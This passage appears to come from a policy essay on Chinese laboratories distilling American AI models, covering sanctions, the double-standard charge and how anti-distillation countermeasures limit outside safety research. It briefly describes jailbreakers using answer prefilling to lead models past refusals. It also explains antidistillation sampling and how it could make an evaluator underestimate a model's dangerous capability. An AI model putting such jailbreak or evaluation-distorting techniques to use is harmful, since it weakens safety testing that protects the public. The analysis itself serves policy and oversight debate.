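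Uren doubts that any of this would stop distillation, because the grey market in American models has plenty of other customers and the transcripts that laboratories buy are only a by-product. He thinks only something as drastic as the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 would work, but that suspension also kept everyone else from using the model. He also thinks Washington lacks the leverage, and the June decision not to list DeepSeek supports that view.

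The best reply to Uren is that penalties could work without closing the market. They would only have to persuade a few large companies that the risk was too high, and Uren himself calls action against specific companies "more promising". Alibaba, for example, could lose shareholders and customers abroad. Running 5,000 false accounts for Alibaba may also leave enough evidence to justify a sanction, whereas quietly buying transcripts from a vendor probably won't. Penalties would therefore probably push laboratories towards buying transcripts, which could reduce the largest campaigns but would also make the origin of the training data harder to trace.

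### The charge of a double standard

American AI companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing several of the companies over this. After Anthropic's February accusation, Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

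Just Security argues that the Chinese laboratories' conduct differs from American developers' copying of writers' work because the laboratories used tens of thousands of false accounts to get past restrictions, and because American courts can deal with American companies. The false accounts are a real difference, although the article concedes that American developers may also have broken websites' terms when they collected text. The courts give writers a way to pursue complaints, but that doesn't make copying their work any more acceptable.

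The better argument for protecting AI companies from distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, is that the government may protect national security however badly the companies have behaved. That argument holds only if distillation harms national security. Just Security expects copied abilities to reach the Chinese military without their safeguards, but no public record yet confirms that the military uses a system trained on American models' answers. Critics can fairly ask for that evidence before Congress gives AI companies a protection that the writers whose work they copied never had.

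A related objection is that American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. Because they usually have a licence, this is a stronger argument that penalties could hurt American companies than that the United States is being hypocritical. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Freezing a Chinese laboratory's property could disrupt payments, hosting and licences for companies that use its models. Just Security suggests exemptions and time to adjust, but a start-up that had built its whole product on Qwen or Kimi might still have to replace the model.

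### What countermeasures do to outside oversight

Providers have already reduced what outsiders can see. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries instead of their models' full reasoning, and that many providers now restrict access to token probabilities because of the risk of copying. Anthropic has also stopped letting customers write the first words of Claude's answer, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Safety researchers used that feature to test how easily a model could be led past a refusal. People trying to jailbreak the model used it too, so removing it also had a safety benefit.

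These limits are documented, and so is the basic problem they create for researchers, which is that a summary may leave out the one revealing sentence. The number of outside studies the limits have prevented is unknown.

Altered answers could do more damage because the researcher wouldn't know about them. One published method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses each token. In simplified form, the new probability p′ of a token v is proportional to

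p(v) × e^(λd(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's usual probability, d(v) is an estimate of how much the token would harm a student trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = 0 the answers are normal. In tests on school mathematics problems, one setting lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent but also lowered the teacher's by about 20 per cent.

If a provider mistook an outside evaluator for a distiller and altered its model's answers in this way, the evaluator could report that the model was less dangerous than it is. A model that can solve 80 of 100 dangerous chemistry problems might appear to solve only 64. This is conjecture, but the mistake would be easy to make, because evaluators often open a new account and immediately send thousands of automated requests, one of the patterns that the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for.

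The protection gained in return may be small. Libon and colleagues found that deleting the repetitive passages the method tends to produce made the student significantly more accurate than the original tests had suggested. They warn that a defence tested only against a careless attacker gives companies and auditors false assurance.

Stricter identity checks are less of a problem for official testers than for independent researchers. CAISI and UK AISI already get special access to American models, including versions without filters, and a provider could also exempt them from altered answers. Independent researchers have no such arrangement, and OpenAI has already cancelled Agarwal's key, though over biology questions rather than suspected distillation. The critics in 何's report want H.R. 8283 to protect safety research explicitly.

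It is also uncertain whether accusations make Chinese developers publish less, and the known cases are mixed. In 2024, fear of a complaint under OpenAI's terms led Huang and colleagues to withhold part of their method for distilling o1. But DeepSeek disclosed more about V3's training data when Nature's referees questioned it, months after OpenAI's accusation, and Moonshot published a 47-page report on K3 five days after the White House accused it of theft. Developers may keep publishing their designs but say less about their data, which reviewers most need to trace a model's origin.

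Sanctions could also cut off conversations about safety. An American researcher might avoid advising a listed Chinese laboratory on how to test its models, for fear of breaking export rules. Just Security therefore recommends that any Entity List decision include a narrow exemption for discussions of AI safety and risk.
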